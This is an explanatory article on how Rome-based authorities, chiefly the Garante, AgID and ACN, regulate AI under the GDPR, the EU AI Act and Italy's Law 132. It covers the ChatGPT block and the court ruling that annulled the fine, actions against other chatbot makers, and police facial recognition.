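# Rome's AI regulators and the Rome Call for AI Ethics

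## Who regulates AI from Rome, and under which laws

The public bodies that supervise artificial intelligence (AI) in Italy are based in Rome. Most of the rules they apply come from two European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems by level of risk. Italian law determines who enforces those rules and adds some of its own, chiefly in Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025 (Law 132), the country's first general statute on AI. Rome also surrounds the Vatican, where a papal academy began the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles, in 2020.

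### The bodies

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) is Italy's data protection authority. Parliament elects its four board members, two from each chamber, for a single seven-year term, and no minister can give them instructions. The Garante has a long record outside AI. In 2025 it issued 506 corrective and sanctioning measures and collected €37.7 million in fines, according to Radiocor's *Privacy*, a news agency summary of its annual report. It also answered 4,288 complaints.

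Two other bodies, both part of the government, supervise AI specifically. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) mainly brings public administration online. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), created in 2021, protects the country's networks. The prime minister appoints the head of each.

The government and parliament write the laws that all three apply. Roma Capitale, the city government, has no regulatory power over AI companies. It buys and runs AI systems for its own services, so the rules bind it too. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is a separate sovereign under a 1929 treaty. It can persuade Italians and Italian companies, but it cannot make Italian law.

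### What EU law supplies

Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal bases, which include the person's consent, a contract, a legal duty and the "legitimate interests" of whoever does the processing. Developers train chatbots on text that contains a great deal of personal data, and the chatbots collect more from their users, so both the training and the collection need a legal basis. If a company has no legal basis, or fails to tell people what it does with their data, the data protection authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

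The authority can also order a company to limit or stop the processing, even provisionally before an investigation ends. Such an order effectively shuts down an online service in that country if the service cannot run without personal data. The Garante blocked ChatGPT this way in 2023.

The one-stop-shop rule determines which data protection authority can act against a company. A company with a main establishment in the EU answers mainly to the authority of that country, which leads the case, while other national authorities can comment and object. If a company has no establishment in the EU, any national authority can proceed against it within its own country. In urgent cases, an authority that is not in the lead can also impose measures in its own country for up to three months. The Garante's power over a foreign AI company therefore depends a good deal on whether that company has opened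 a European headquarters, and where.

The EU AI Act works more like product safety law. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems (in hiring, credit and policing, for example), requires disclosure of chatbots and synthetic content, and leaves most other software alone. Two kinds of national authority enforce it. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that test high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority inspects systems on sale or in use and can order corrections or impose fines. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

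The European Commission's AI Office in Brussels, not national authorities, oversees general-purpose models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT. Privacy law, rather than AI law, therefore gives Rome's regulators their strongest power over the makers of those models.

The EU also changed the act's timetable in July 2026 through the "digital omnibus" on AI (Parlamento europeo e Consiglio, *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744*, 2026). Fabi reported that transparency duties would start on 2 August 2026, while those for high-risk systems would wait until 2027 (*AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, 2026). Since 2 December, the EU has also banned AI systems used to make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material (Tremolada, *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?*, 2026).

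### Law 132

Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio presented Law 132 to the Senate as bill 1146 on 20 May 2024. The Senate passed it on 20 March 2025, and the Chamber of Deputies passed an amended version on 25 June, by 136 votes to 94 with 5 abstentions. Because both chambers of the Italian parliament have to approve the same text, the bill returned to the Senate, which accepted the amended version on 17 September. The law took effect on 10 October 2025, according to the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), Italy's official journal.

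The main opposition party, the Partito Democratico, said in *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a dossier from the day of the Chamber vote, that it voted against the bill because the bill lacked resources and failed to protect workers and sensitive data. The final text supports the party's criticism about resources, at least for the regulators. Article 27 rules out any new public spending except €300,000 a year, for two years, on pilot projects at the foreign ministry. Article 23, however, authorises up to €1 billion of investment in AI, cybersecurity and related companies, from an existing venture capital fund.

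Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, described the bill to deputies as a set of provisions of principle (Stanzione (2025), in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*). Much of the law is exactly that. But the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) also contains a number of concrete rules:

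- **Children.** Under-14s need a parent's consent to access AI technologies and for the data processing that follows. From 14 to 17 they can consent to the processing themselves, provided the information they get is easy to find and understand.
- **Professions.** Lawyers, accountants and other members of the "intellectual professions" may use AI only for supporting tasks, and their own intellectual work must predominate. They have to tell clients, in plain language, which systems they use.
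- **Work.** Employers must inform workers about their use of AI, in the cases that an existing 1997 decree covers.
- **Officials, doctors and judges.** AI may support a decision, but the human decides. In public administration that person alone carries the responsibility.
- **Copyright.** The law inserts the word "human" into the definition of a protected work. A work made with AI tools still qualifies if it results from the author's own intellectual labour. Developers may mine text and data that they can lawfully access, within the exceptions that copyright law already had, and mining outside them is now an offence.
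- **Deepfakes.** Anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices without the person's consent, where the material could pass as genuine, faces one to five years in prison. Usually the victim has to file a complaint first.

Some of the rules are much easier to enforce than others. The deepfake offence has a definition, a penalty and prosecutors to apply it. The article on children has no method for checking a user's age and no penalty of its own, so in practice it depends on the GDPR and the Garante. The article on professions also has no penalty, and it provides no way to tell whether a brief is mainly the lawyer's own thinking.

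Under Article 3(5), Law 132 creates no new obligations beyond those in the EU AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. This is most naturally read as meaning only that Italy has not added to the requirements a developer must meet to sell an AI system, because the law does add duties for people who use AI in their jobs, conditions for children's access, and new crimes. The law therefore changes much more for an Italian lawyer who uses a chatbot than for the company that built it.

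Article 8 directly strengthens the Garante. It lets public and non-profit bodies, and private firms working with them, reuse health data stripped of direct identifiers for AI research without asking patients again. They must notify the Garante and can start after thirty days unless it blocks them. The safeguard therefore depends on the Garante's capacity to review notifications within that time.

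The law left enforcement arrangements to later legislative decrees. Italy's constitution lets the government issue these when parliament delegates lawmaking to it within stated limits. Article 24 gave the government twelve months to write decrees adapting Italian law to the EU AI Act, after hearing parliamentary committees and the Garante.

### AgID, ACN and Decree 179

Article 20 of Law 132 divides the work between the two agencies. AgID is the notifying authority and promotes AI innovation. ACN is the market surveillance authority, responsible for inspections and penalties, and Italy's single point of contact with the EU institutions. The article does not change the Garante's powers or name it as an AI authority. It keeps a role for the three financial supervisors: the Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS.

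For the next year, there were no detailed national rules on how ACN should carry out its role. The cabinet approved two draft decrees at first reading in June 2026 (Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026)). The draft on the authorities' powers reached the Senate on 3 July as Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). It became Legislative Decree 179 on 7 October 2026, three days before the twelve-month deadline. The government published it on 8 October, and it took effect on 23 October. Its companion, Decree 160, covers liability and police use of AI, including live facial recognition.

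Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, a legal commentary on Decree 179, sets out who does what under the final text:

| Authority | Role under Decree 179 |
|---|---|
| AgID | Notifying authority: assesses and monitors the bodies that test AI systems |
| ACN | General market surveillance authority and contact point for the EU |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB, IVASS | Surveillance of high-risk AI in banking, finance and insurance |
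| Garante | Surveillance in the fields of article 74(8) of the EU AI Act, among them biometrics and justice |

The Garante's place in that table is the main change from Law 132. Article 74(8) covers high-risk AI in policing, migration and border control, the courts and elections. The Garante can now inspect these systems as AI products, as well as check how they handle personal data.

Garante Privacy's formal opinion on the draft, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), gives the clearest account of the powers. Under the draft, AgID audits the testing bodies at regular intervals and on special occasions, and can restrict, suspend or revoke their status. ACN registers high-risk systems and opens cases after serious incidents, after complaints or on its own initiative. It can call on the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, for help.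 Law 132 had already required that, at a minimum, the surveillance authority be able to demand information from providers, inspect remotely or on site without warning, and check tests that companies run in real conditions. It had also bound the government to the EU act's limits on fines, so the European ceilings of 7% and 3% of turnover apply to the fines ACN can impose.

AgID and ACN also run a joint regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under the authorities' supervision before launch.

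Some of the draft had little to do with regulators. Article 40 forbids employers to hire or dismiss someone, or change their contract, by automated processing alone. A person with real authority must make the final decision, and the worker can ask for an intelligible explanation of the part AI played. Article 49 extends trade secret protection to the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. This helps developers but fits poorly with Law 132's principles of transparency and explainability.

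In the short run, ACN has less to do than the decree suggests, because the duties for high-risk systems, which are most of what a market surveillance authority checks, do not apply until 2027. Until then, it can act on the bans and on transparency.

### How independent the authorities are

EU law has more than one standard of independence for regulators, and much of the Italian dispute is about which one applies. The GDPR requires "complete independence" of data protection authorities, whose members may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. Article 70 of the EU AI Act is looser. It requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias, but does not require them to be separate from the government. The act is stricter for the fields covered by article 74(8), where a country must appoint its data protection authority or another body that meets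 the conditions of Directive 2016/680, the GDPR's counterpart for police and criminal justice.

AgID and ACN would not pass the GDPR's test, since the prime minister appoints the people who run them. It is less clear whether they pass the looser test of article 70, and several provisions of Law 132 count against them. A committee at the prime minister's office, made up of the two agencies' directors and the head of the government's digital department, coordinates their work. The government writes the national AI strategy in agreement with both agencies, which have a mandate to promote AI as well as police it. ACN also sends representatives to the governing bodies of the venture capital funds that will invest the €1 billion, so it may have to inspect and fine companies in which those funds hold shares. Article 6 excludes ACN's own national security work from the law's general scope, although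 that work must still respect fundamental rights and democratic debate, and the law's standards for data quality and transparency still apply to the development of AI systems. None of this proves that ACN will be lenient, but a company it fined, or a competitor of a firm that avoided a fine, would have reasonable grounds to question its impartiality.

The European Commission raised the issue while the bill was still in the Senate. In early November 2024 it sent Italy a "detailed opinion", a formal objection under the procedure by which EU countries notify draft technical rules. Hermes Center (2025), an Italian digital rights group that found the document mentioned in Senate committee papers, reported that it included a call for Italy to meet the independence levels of Directive 2016/680. Hermes presented this as a standard for national AI authorities in general, but the EU AI Act attaches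 the directive's conditions only to article 74(8), so the demand was probably narrower than Hermes suggested. The Commission also objected to two other provisions of the bill, according to Burelli (2025), an EU law scholar at the University of Milan, who identified four further possible breaches of the EU AI Act. One of the two provisions, article 5(1)(d), survives in the final law as a clause steering public buyers towards AI suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres.

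Opposition senators wanted a new, dedicated regulator, which they had proposed in September 2024 in Senato della Repubblica's *Istituzione dell’Autorità nazionale per l’intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (2024). A new authority would have avoided mixing promotion with policing, but it would have cost money and taken time to staff. Italy missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for naming authorities even with two existing agencies.

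The government responded in its legislation by keeping AgID and ACN in article 20 and using Decree 179 to give the Garante the fields covered by article 74(8). This resolves the Commission's objection where the act is strictest, because the Garante already meets the directive's conditions. For everything else, the government relies on the wording of article 70, which requires impartial conduct and does not forbid a government agency. That reading of the text is sound, but it does not address the venture capital seats.

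The Garante's opinion on the draft decree, adopted on 14 July 2026 and publicised on 29 July, was favourable and did not contest the agencies' independence. It set four conditions about the Garante's own position. The Garante wanted the power to issue guidelines in its fields, as the other authorities can. It wanted its usual procedure for fines to apply, including the rule on where the proceeds go. It asked the government to settle who is liable when the Garante certifies a system, which is its task for some biometric systems. It also wanted a part in sandbox projects that involve personal data, which the EU AI Act requires and the draft had left out. It suggested, without making it a condition, that the ban on fully automated employment decisions should cover evaluations of workers. The final decree has 54 articles against the draft's 51, by the count of the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore in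 Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), but the increase alone does not show that the government accepted any of the Garante's requests.

The Garante complained most sharply about money. The draft, like Law 132, ruled out new spending, and the Garante said its funds were already too small for its existing work, including its new role under article 74(8). The government cannot tell the Garante what to decide about a police force's facial recognition system, but the Garante depends on the state budget to pay the engineers and inspectors it needs to examine one.

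## The Garante's orders against AI companies

Since 2023 the Garante has blocked or fined the companies behind ChatGPT, Replika, DeepSeek, Clothoff and Character.AI. All are foreign, so under the one-stop-shop rule the Garante's power over each depended mainly on whether the company had an establishment in the EU. OpenAI set one up during the ChatGPT case, and the Garante lost its €15 million fine against the company as a result.

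### The ChatGPT block

OpenAI, based in California, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug in an open-source software library showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and notified the Irish data protection authority on 23 March, because it was about to open a subsidiary in Ireland. It did not notify the Garante, which learned of the breach from the press.

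On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order that provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The breach had prompted the inquiry, but the order rested on broader concerns. OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no evident legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. ChatGPT also produced false statements about real people. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

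The Garante agreed on 11 April to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists in full. In substance, OpenAI had to:

- explain its training to users and to everyone else whose data it had collected, and show users that notice before they signed up;
- let both groups object to the use of their data for training;
- correct false personal data, or delete it where correction was technically impossible;
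- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interests instead;
- ask users their age at once, and introduce real age checks by 30 September;
- run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It had chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis, published opt-out forms and started asking for dates of birth. Correcting errors was harder. OpenAI said it would try to fix them by further training and, if that failed, would keep the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. It later hired a contractor, Yoti, to check ages, either by scanning an identity document or by estimating the user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

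The block succeeded in changing ChatGPT. OpenAI, which had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, made significant changes in four weeks and offered some of them, such as the form for objecting to training, to users across Europe. The block was less effective at keeping Italians off ChatGPT, since anyone with a virtual private network could appear to be in another country.

### Decision 755

After the service returned, the Garante still had to rule on what OpenAI had done before the block. It sent the company formal charges on 26 January 2024. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment and so became OpenAI's lead authority. The Garante then pursued only the breaches that it regarded as complete before that date. It adopted Decision 755 on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December.

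| Subject | What the Garante alleged | OpenAI's defence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | OpenAI could not prove that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it began | The GDPR did not apply until Europeans took up ChatGPT as a service | €9 million, together with the next two |
| Transparency | The privacy policy was only in English, hard to find at sign-up, and had no information for non-users | OpenAI had published over 170 posts, papers and notices since 2016 | (included above) |
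| Children | OpenAI had no age checks | Neither the GDPR nor Italian law requires them | (included above) |
| Data breach | OpenAI did not notify the Garante | It notified Ireland within 72 hours and expected the Irish authority to share the report | €320,000 |
| Information campaign | OpenAI ran its campaign without the Garante's agreement | It acted in good faith, at short notice and without a marketing department | €5.68 million |

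More than a third of the fine was therefore for a badly handled publicity campaign. OpenAI had bought space in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, without showing the Garante any of it beforehand. In Decision 755, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run the campaign again, for six months and across all the main Italian media.

The total fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The Garante treated the company's negligence as serious and rejected the argument that a research organisation could not have foreseen its success. It gave credit for improvements made after the block, and said in its public announcement that the amount reflected OpenAI's cooperation (Garante Privacy, 2024).

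In its decision, the Garante faulted OpenAI for failing to show that it had picked a legal basis in time. This finding is narrower than the Garante's statement, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Italy’s Privacy Watchdog Fines OpenAI for ChatGPT’s Violations*, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". The decision leaves open whether legitimate interests, the basis OpenAI eventually picked, can justify training on personal data from the web. The Garante sent Ireland the complaint about false output, along with other breaches that it thought were still going on.

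### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

OpenAI challenged the fine and the campaign order on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. Filing the challenge had already suspended the campaign order automatically. On 18 March 2026, in judgment 4153/2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision on the first ground, jurisdiction, and did not rule on the other nine.

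The GDPR has no express rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment while a case against it is open. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. The opinion is not binding, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) treated it as an authoritative guide. Under the opinion, a company that opens its main or only EU establishment during a proceeding benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the case passes to the authority of that country. Jurisdiction can change in this way until there is a final decision. The Garante was therefore entitled to open its case in January 2024, but it should have handed the case over in February, and by November it had no power to impose a fine.

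The Garante argued in its defence that completed breaches differ from continuing ones. It had sent the continuing ones to Dublin and kept the rest, and it cited a passage where the EDPB described its opinion as dealing "mainly" with continuing infringements. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the EDPB was just noting that a company is more likely to move during a long infringement than a short one.

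She also thought the distinction would be unworkable. It is often unclear whether a breach has ended, and a court would have to examine the merits to find out which authority could examine them. One investigation could end up split between two authorities, as this one had. The Garante's appeal to the principle that laws are not retroactive also failed, because the existence of an Irish establishment was a change in the facts, and the law had stayed the same throughout.

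An authority other than the lead authority can act if a case affects only one country, if provisional measures are urgently needed, or if the lead authority declines to take the case. The judge found that none of these exceptions applied. Other national authorities investigating the same conduct had already sent their files to Ireland.

The judge's reasoning is weaker where she cited, as further support, two rulings of Italy's Court of Cassation. In both, the Garante's power depended on an Italian company or a stable organisation in Italy, and she noted that OpenAI had neither. Read broadly, this would stop the Garante from fining any company without an Italian office. That is hard to reconcile with her finding that the Garante had properly opened the case when OpenAI had no recognised establishment anywhere in the EU. The result does not depend on this passage, but other companies' lawyers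 will probably quote it.

It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed, which it could do only to the Court of Cassation and on points of law. The Garante announced on its website that it had "temporarily removed" the decision after the judgment, which suggests that it did not yet regard the matter as closed. It is also unclear what the Irish authority has done with its part of the file, and that authority is not known to have penalised OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Garante kept the breaches in Decision 755 because it believed it had the power to punish them itself. Unless someone has since sent them to the Irish authority, no authority may be dealing with them.

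### The dispute over the one-stop-shop

Lawyers have read the result differently. The US law firm Wilson Sonsini, which lists the case among its client highlights, celebrated it in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). The Italian-based firm ADVANT Nctm was more careful, and its *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) called the result a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

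The main complaint is that companies can game the system. A company can launch across Europe with no establishment there, wait to see which authorities object, and then open an office in a country it prefers. Any case still open elsewhere then moves to that country, even after years of work.

OpenAI's timeline makes it hard to see the incorporation of its Irish subsidiary as an escape from the Garante. The company incorporated the subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian block, and says it had been planning to do so before the data breach. But Ireland's formal recognition came less than three weeks after the Garante's charges and had the same effect as an escape.

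The case for a single lead authority is that a company trains a model once and releases it everywhere. Without a lead, dozens of authorities could issue conflicting orders about the same training data. The other authorities still have a say, and the EDPB settles disputes they cannot resolve. A cut-off at the final decision is also easy to apply, and it makes the authority that decides a case more likely to be able to enforce the result.

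That is a good reason to have a lead authority, but a weaker reason to move a case that is nearly finished. The EU could let an authority complete a case about conduct that ended before the company moved, though this would lead to the borderline disputes that worried the judge. The Garante could also have been quicker. It had more than ten months between the block and Ireland's recognition to reach a final decision, but took nearly all of that time to send formal charges.

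The judgment leaves intact the power the Garante used for the 2023 block and its temporary emergency powers over companies that answer to another authority. The Garante can also still open inquiries. According to Garante Privacy's list of notices, it opened one into OpenAI's video generator Sora on 8 March 2024, three weeks after Ireland became the lead authority. On the court's reasoning, though, Ireland's authority would normally make the final decision on Sora.

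### Companies without a European establishment

Replika is a chatbot that its maker, Luka Inc. of San Francisco, markets as a virtual friend. The Garante blocked the chatbot in February 2023, citing risks to children, almost two months before blocking ChatGPT. The regulator conditionally suspended the Replika block that June, then fined Luka €5 million on 10 April 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Garante had found Replika had no legal basis for processing users' data and no way of keeping children out.

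Luka was answerable to the Garante because it had no EU establishment, so it cannot use the argument that worked for OpenAI unless it acquired one before the fine. Luka has nevertheless gone to court, and its challenge is pending, according to a note on Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

The most recent case concerns Character.AI, a US service on which users, including minors, talk to invented characters. On 3 July 2026 the Garante fined its maker, Character Technologies, €158,000. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante objected to poor information for users, weak age checks and a late assessment of the risks to their data. The Garante gave the company 120 days to report on its fixes, which had to include better age checks, private accounts by default for minors, and a working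 delay before a blocked child could try to register again.

Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* includes article 27 of the GDPR among the breaches by Character Technologies. The article requires a company with no EU establishment to appoint a representative in the EU, and Character Technologies did so late. A representative gives regulators a contact but does not count as an establishment, so appointing one does not move a case to another country. The list of breaches does not include a missing legal basis, which may partly explain why the fine was so much smaller than Luka's.

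On 28 January 2025, days after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular worldwide, the Garante asked the two companies behind it, in Hangzhou and Beijing, what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly unsatisfactory and blocked them on 30 January.

The companies' argument was weak because the GDPR covers firms outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, and Italians had been downloading the app from Italian app stores. DeepSeek also had no EU establishment, so it had no lead authority to which it could refer the Garante. But the Garante had much less leverage over DeepSeek than over OpenAI, which wanted to return to the Italian market and negotiated. The app disappeared from the Italian stores, but the website stayed reachable, at least at first.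 The order also did not stop people from running DeepSeek's freely downloadable models on other companies' servers. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ban as still in force in March 2026.

In October 2025 the Garante issued a similar provisional block against the operator of Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people. The company is based in the British Virgin Islands, according to Garante Privacy (2026). Here too, asserting jurisdiction was easier than enforcing the order. A company with no office, staff or reputation to protect in Europe can ignore an order from Rome, and a fine would be very hard to collect.

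### Reaching companies that have one

The Garante's power is clearest over Italian companies, and it has used this power to influence what foreign developers can obtain. In September 2024 GEDI, the publisher of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, agreed to supply OpenAI with content from its newspapers. On 27 November 2024 the Garante issued a formal warning that the deal could breach the GDPR. Newspaper archives contain personal details of millions of people, including their health and criminal records, and the Garante thought GEDI had not properly worked out its legal basis for sharing them.

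Ireland's data protection authority already supervised OpenAI by then, but GEDI is Italian, so the one-stop-shop did not prevent the Garante from warning it. A warning carries no fine and does not forbid a deal, but it makes it harder for a publisher to claim later that it did not know the risk.

The Garante used another way around the one-stop-shop rule in a much larger case. In November 2026 it fined Meta's Irish company €805 million, over twenty times what it had collected in fines in all of 2025. To suggest posts, the Facebook app for Android had accessed photos and videos on users' phones without specific consent. Meta argued that only Ireland could act. The Garante replied that it was applying the EU's ePrivacy rules, which protect information stored on people's devices and have no one-stop-shop, as imgpress' *Facebook* (2026) reported.

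The case was not about AI training, and Meta denies using the photos for that, according to Sky TG24's *Garante* (2026). But the argument could apply to any AI assistant that reads files on a phone, wherever its maker is based. The Garante has already reserved the right to examine a newer Facebook feature that processes users' photos in the cloud. The ePrivacy route would not help the Garante against a developer that collects personal data from public websites.

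### Web scraping

Most of the text used to train chatbots comes from public websites. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of its initial training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages. Developers and archives gather this material by web scraping, copying pages automatically and in bulk.

In May 2024 the Garante published a notice for website operators on scraping for AI training. It suggests that they put personal data behind a registration page, forbid scraping in their terms of use, watch for unusual traffic, and block bots with tests for human users or with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers should leave alone. These measures are not compulsory, and each operator has to decide what is reasonable given the cost and the technology available.

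These measures have limits. OpenAI says that site owners can use robots.txt to block its crawler, but the file is only a request, and less scrupulous operators can ignore it. Site owners also cannot take back pages that a developer copied years ago.

The notice also leaves open the most important question, whether developers may scrape personal data on the basis of legitimate interests. The Garante said it would address this in its pending investigations, including the one into OpenAI. It did not do so in Decision 755, which the court has since annulled. In December 2024 the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can justify training in some circumstances, but left national authorities to judge each case. For OpenAI, that is now the Irish authority. The Garante may still answer the question itself in the Replika case, because when it fined Luka it also opened a separate inquiry into how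 the company trains its model.

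## AI used by the police and by the city of Rome

The Garante also supervises the use of AI by Italian police forces and city governments. Jurisdiction is rarely a problem, because public bodies, unlike companies, cannot move to another country. The Garante usually objects that no law permits what the police want to do, but the government can then make one. In 2021 the Garante stopped SARI Real Time, a live facial recognition system, on this ground. In 2026 the government issued a decree that allows live recognition.

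### Facial recognition and ordinary cameras

An ordinary surveillance camera records images, and a person has to look at them to recognise anyone. Facial recognition software finds each face in an image, converts it into a set of numbers called a template, and measures how similar that template is to others in a database. If the similarity passes a set threshold, the software reports a possible match.

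In live recognition, the software does this as people walk past, so officers can stop someone on the spot. In after-the-event recognition, police run the software on footage they already have, for example to identify a robber filmed by a shop's camera. The EU AI Act calls both "remote biometric identification". It counts recognition after a short delay as live, so police cannot avoid the stricter rules by waiting a few minutes.

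Live recognition is more intrusive because the software must make a template of everyone who passes. It can also produce many false alerts. If a system wrongly flags one person in a thousand and 50,000 people cross a square in a day, officers get about 50 false alerts, even if nobody they are looking for was there. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false alerts, but officers then miss more of the people they are looking for.

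Since 2 February 2025 the EU has banned police from using live recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may use it only to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Italy had not done so by March 2026, when Hermes Center (2026) and five allied groups pointed out that after-the-event recognition was the only kind usable in Italy.

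### SARI and the moratorium

The interior ministry commissioned two versions of SARI, its "automatic image recognition system". SARI Enterprise compares a photo of an unknown person with the police's collection of mugshots. The Garante cleared it in 2018, reasoning that it sped up a search officers already did by hand.

SARI Real Time was meant for streets and squares. Police would put cameras in a particular area, and the software would compare every face with a watchlist of up to 10,000 people and alert officers to a match. The ministry said it would immediately delete the images of everyone else.

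The Garante adopted an unfavourable opinion on 25 March 2021. It objected that even if the images were deleted, the software would still have to process the face of everyone in the area, including people at political demonstrations who were of no interest to the police. Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority* quoted the Garante's conclusion that the design would amount to indiscriminate mass surveillance.

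The legal objection was narrower. Legislative Decree 51 of 2018, which applies EU data protection rules to the police, lets them process biometric data only where a law or regulation specifically provides for it. The Garante found that none of the provisions cited by the ministry specifically provided for such processing. It wanted a law that defined when police could use the system and who could go on the watch-list, so that police would not have wide discretion. The opinion therefore blocked SARI Real Time as it stood, but a new law could still authorize it.

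In December 2021 parliament suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places by public authorities and private companies until it passed a law on the subject or until the end of 2023. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2025. The moratorium did not cover ordinary cameras. It also exempted police work if the Garante gave a favourable opinion, so it mainly restrained city councils, shops and transport companies.

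It is unclear whether the moratorium is still in force. Hermes and its allies were campaigning over a further extension in March 2026, after the second deadline had passed. Even if it has lapsed, councils and companies cannot freely use facial recognition, because the GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people except on a few grounds, and a council would need a law that allowed it. But without the moratorium's clear, flat ban, the Garante would have to find out about each project and examine it under the GDPR.

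### Trento, Como and the Rome metro

The Garante had already examined some projects this way. In February 2020 it found that the northern city of Como had no legal basis for the facial recognition cameras it had installed near a railway station.

The Trento case concerned the city's part in EU-funded research projects that used AI, but not facial recognition, to detect threats to public safety. The city supplied footage from street cameras and sound from street microphones to one project, MARVEL. It also supplied camera footage to another, PROTECTOR, in which researchers analysed social media messages for hatred against religious groups. In January 2024 the Garante fined Trento €50,000 and ordered it to delete the data. The Garante found that the city had no legal basis for the processing, had not anonymised the data well enough and had shared it with outside partners. Trento said at the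 time that it might appeal.

The fine was small, but the reasoning could affect many "smart city" projects. Trento had treated the work as research and relied on anonymisation to protect people. But what people say in a recorded street conversation can still identify them after their voices are altered.

In May 2024 the Garante gave Roma Capitale, the city government, 15 days to explain press reports that it planned to install facial recognition cameras in metro stations before the 2025 Jubilee, a Catholic holy year that brings millions of pilgrims to Rome. The cameras would reportedly detect disorderly behaviour by people with a record of misconduct. The Garante asked how the system would work, what it was for and what its legal basis was, and reminded the city of the moratorium.

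It is unclear what the city replied, and the Garante is not known to have penalised it. The Garante's questions may have been enough to discourage the plan. They came before the Jubilee, whereas the Trento ruling came after Trento had collected the data.

### The 2026 police decree

Law 132 required the government to regulate police use of AI. The cabinet approved a draft decree at first reading on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament on 24 June. The draft also covered new crimes and compensation for harm caused by AI, according to the government's *Relazione illustrativa* (2026).

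The government argued that the draft allowed targeted searches, not general surveillance. Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi promised that there would be "no generalised Big Brother", Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Police would use live recognition only for specific dangers, such as terrorism, and to find missing people and victims of serious crimes. After a crime, they would use recorded images to identify people already under suspicion. The argument has some force, because the EU exceptions exist for such cases and Italian police could not use them without a national law.

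Opposition parties and privacy groups replied that the draft risked mass surveillance without enough judicial oversight, according to the OECD's *Italian Government Faces Backlash Over Expanded Police Use of AI Facial Recognition* (2026). Some also protested in the street. The most detailed objections were in a submission to the Chamber of Deputies, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Its main demand was to delete Article 10, on after-the-event recognition of people who enter places or events with public order concerns. It also called for annual reports to parliament and for removing drug trafficking from the scope of live recognition, and questioned whether parliament's delegation to the government was constitutional.

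Article 10 covers after-the-event recognition at stadiums and large events. For police to search the footage later, the cameras have to capture everyone who enters, even if police are looking for only one suspect. The article is easy to overlook because after-the-event recognition sounds milder than live recognition.

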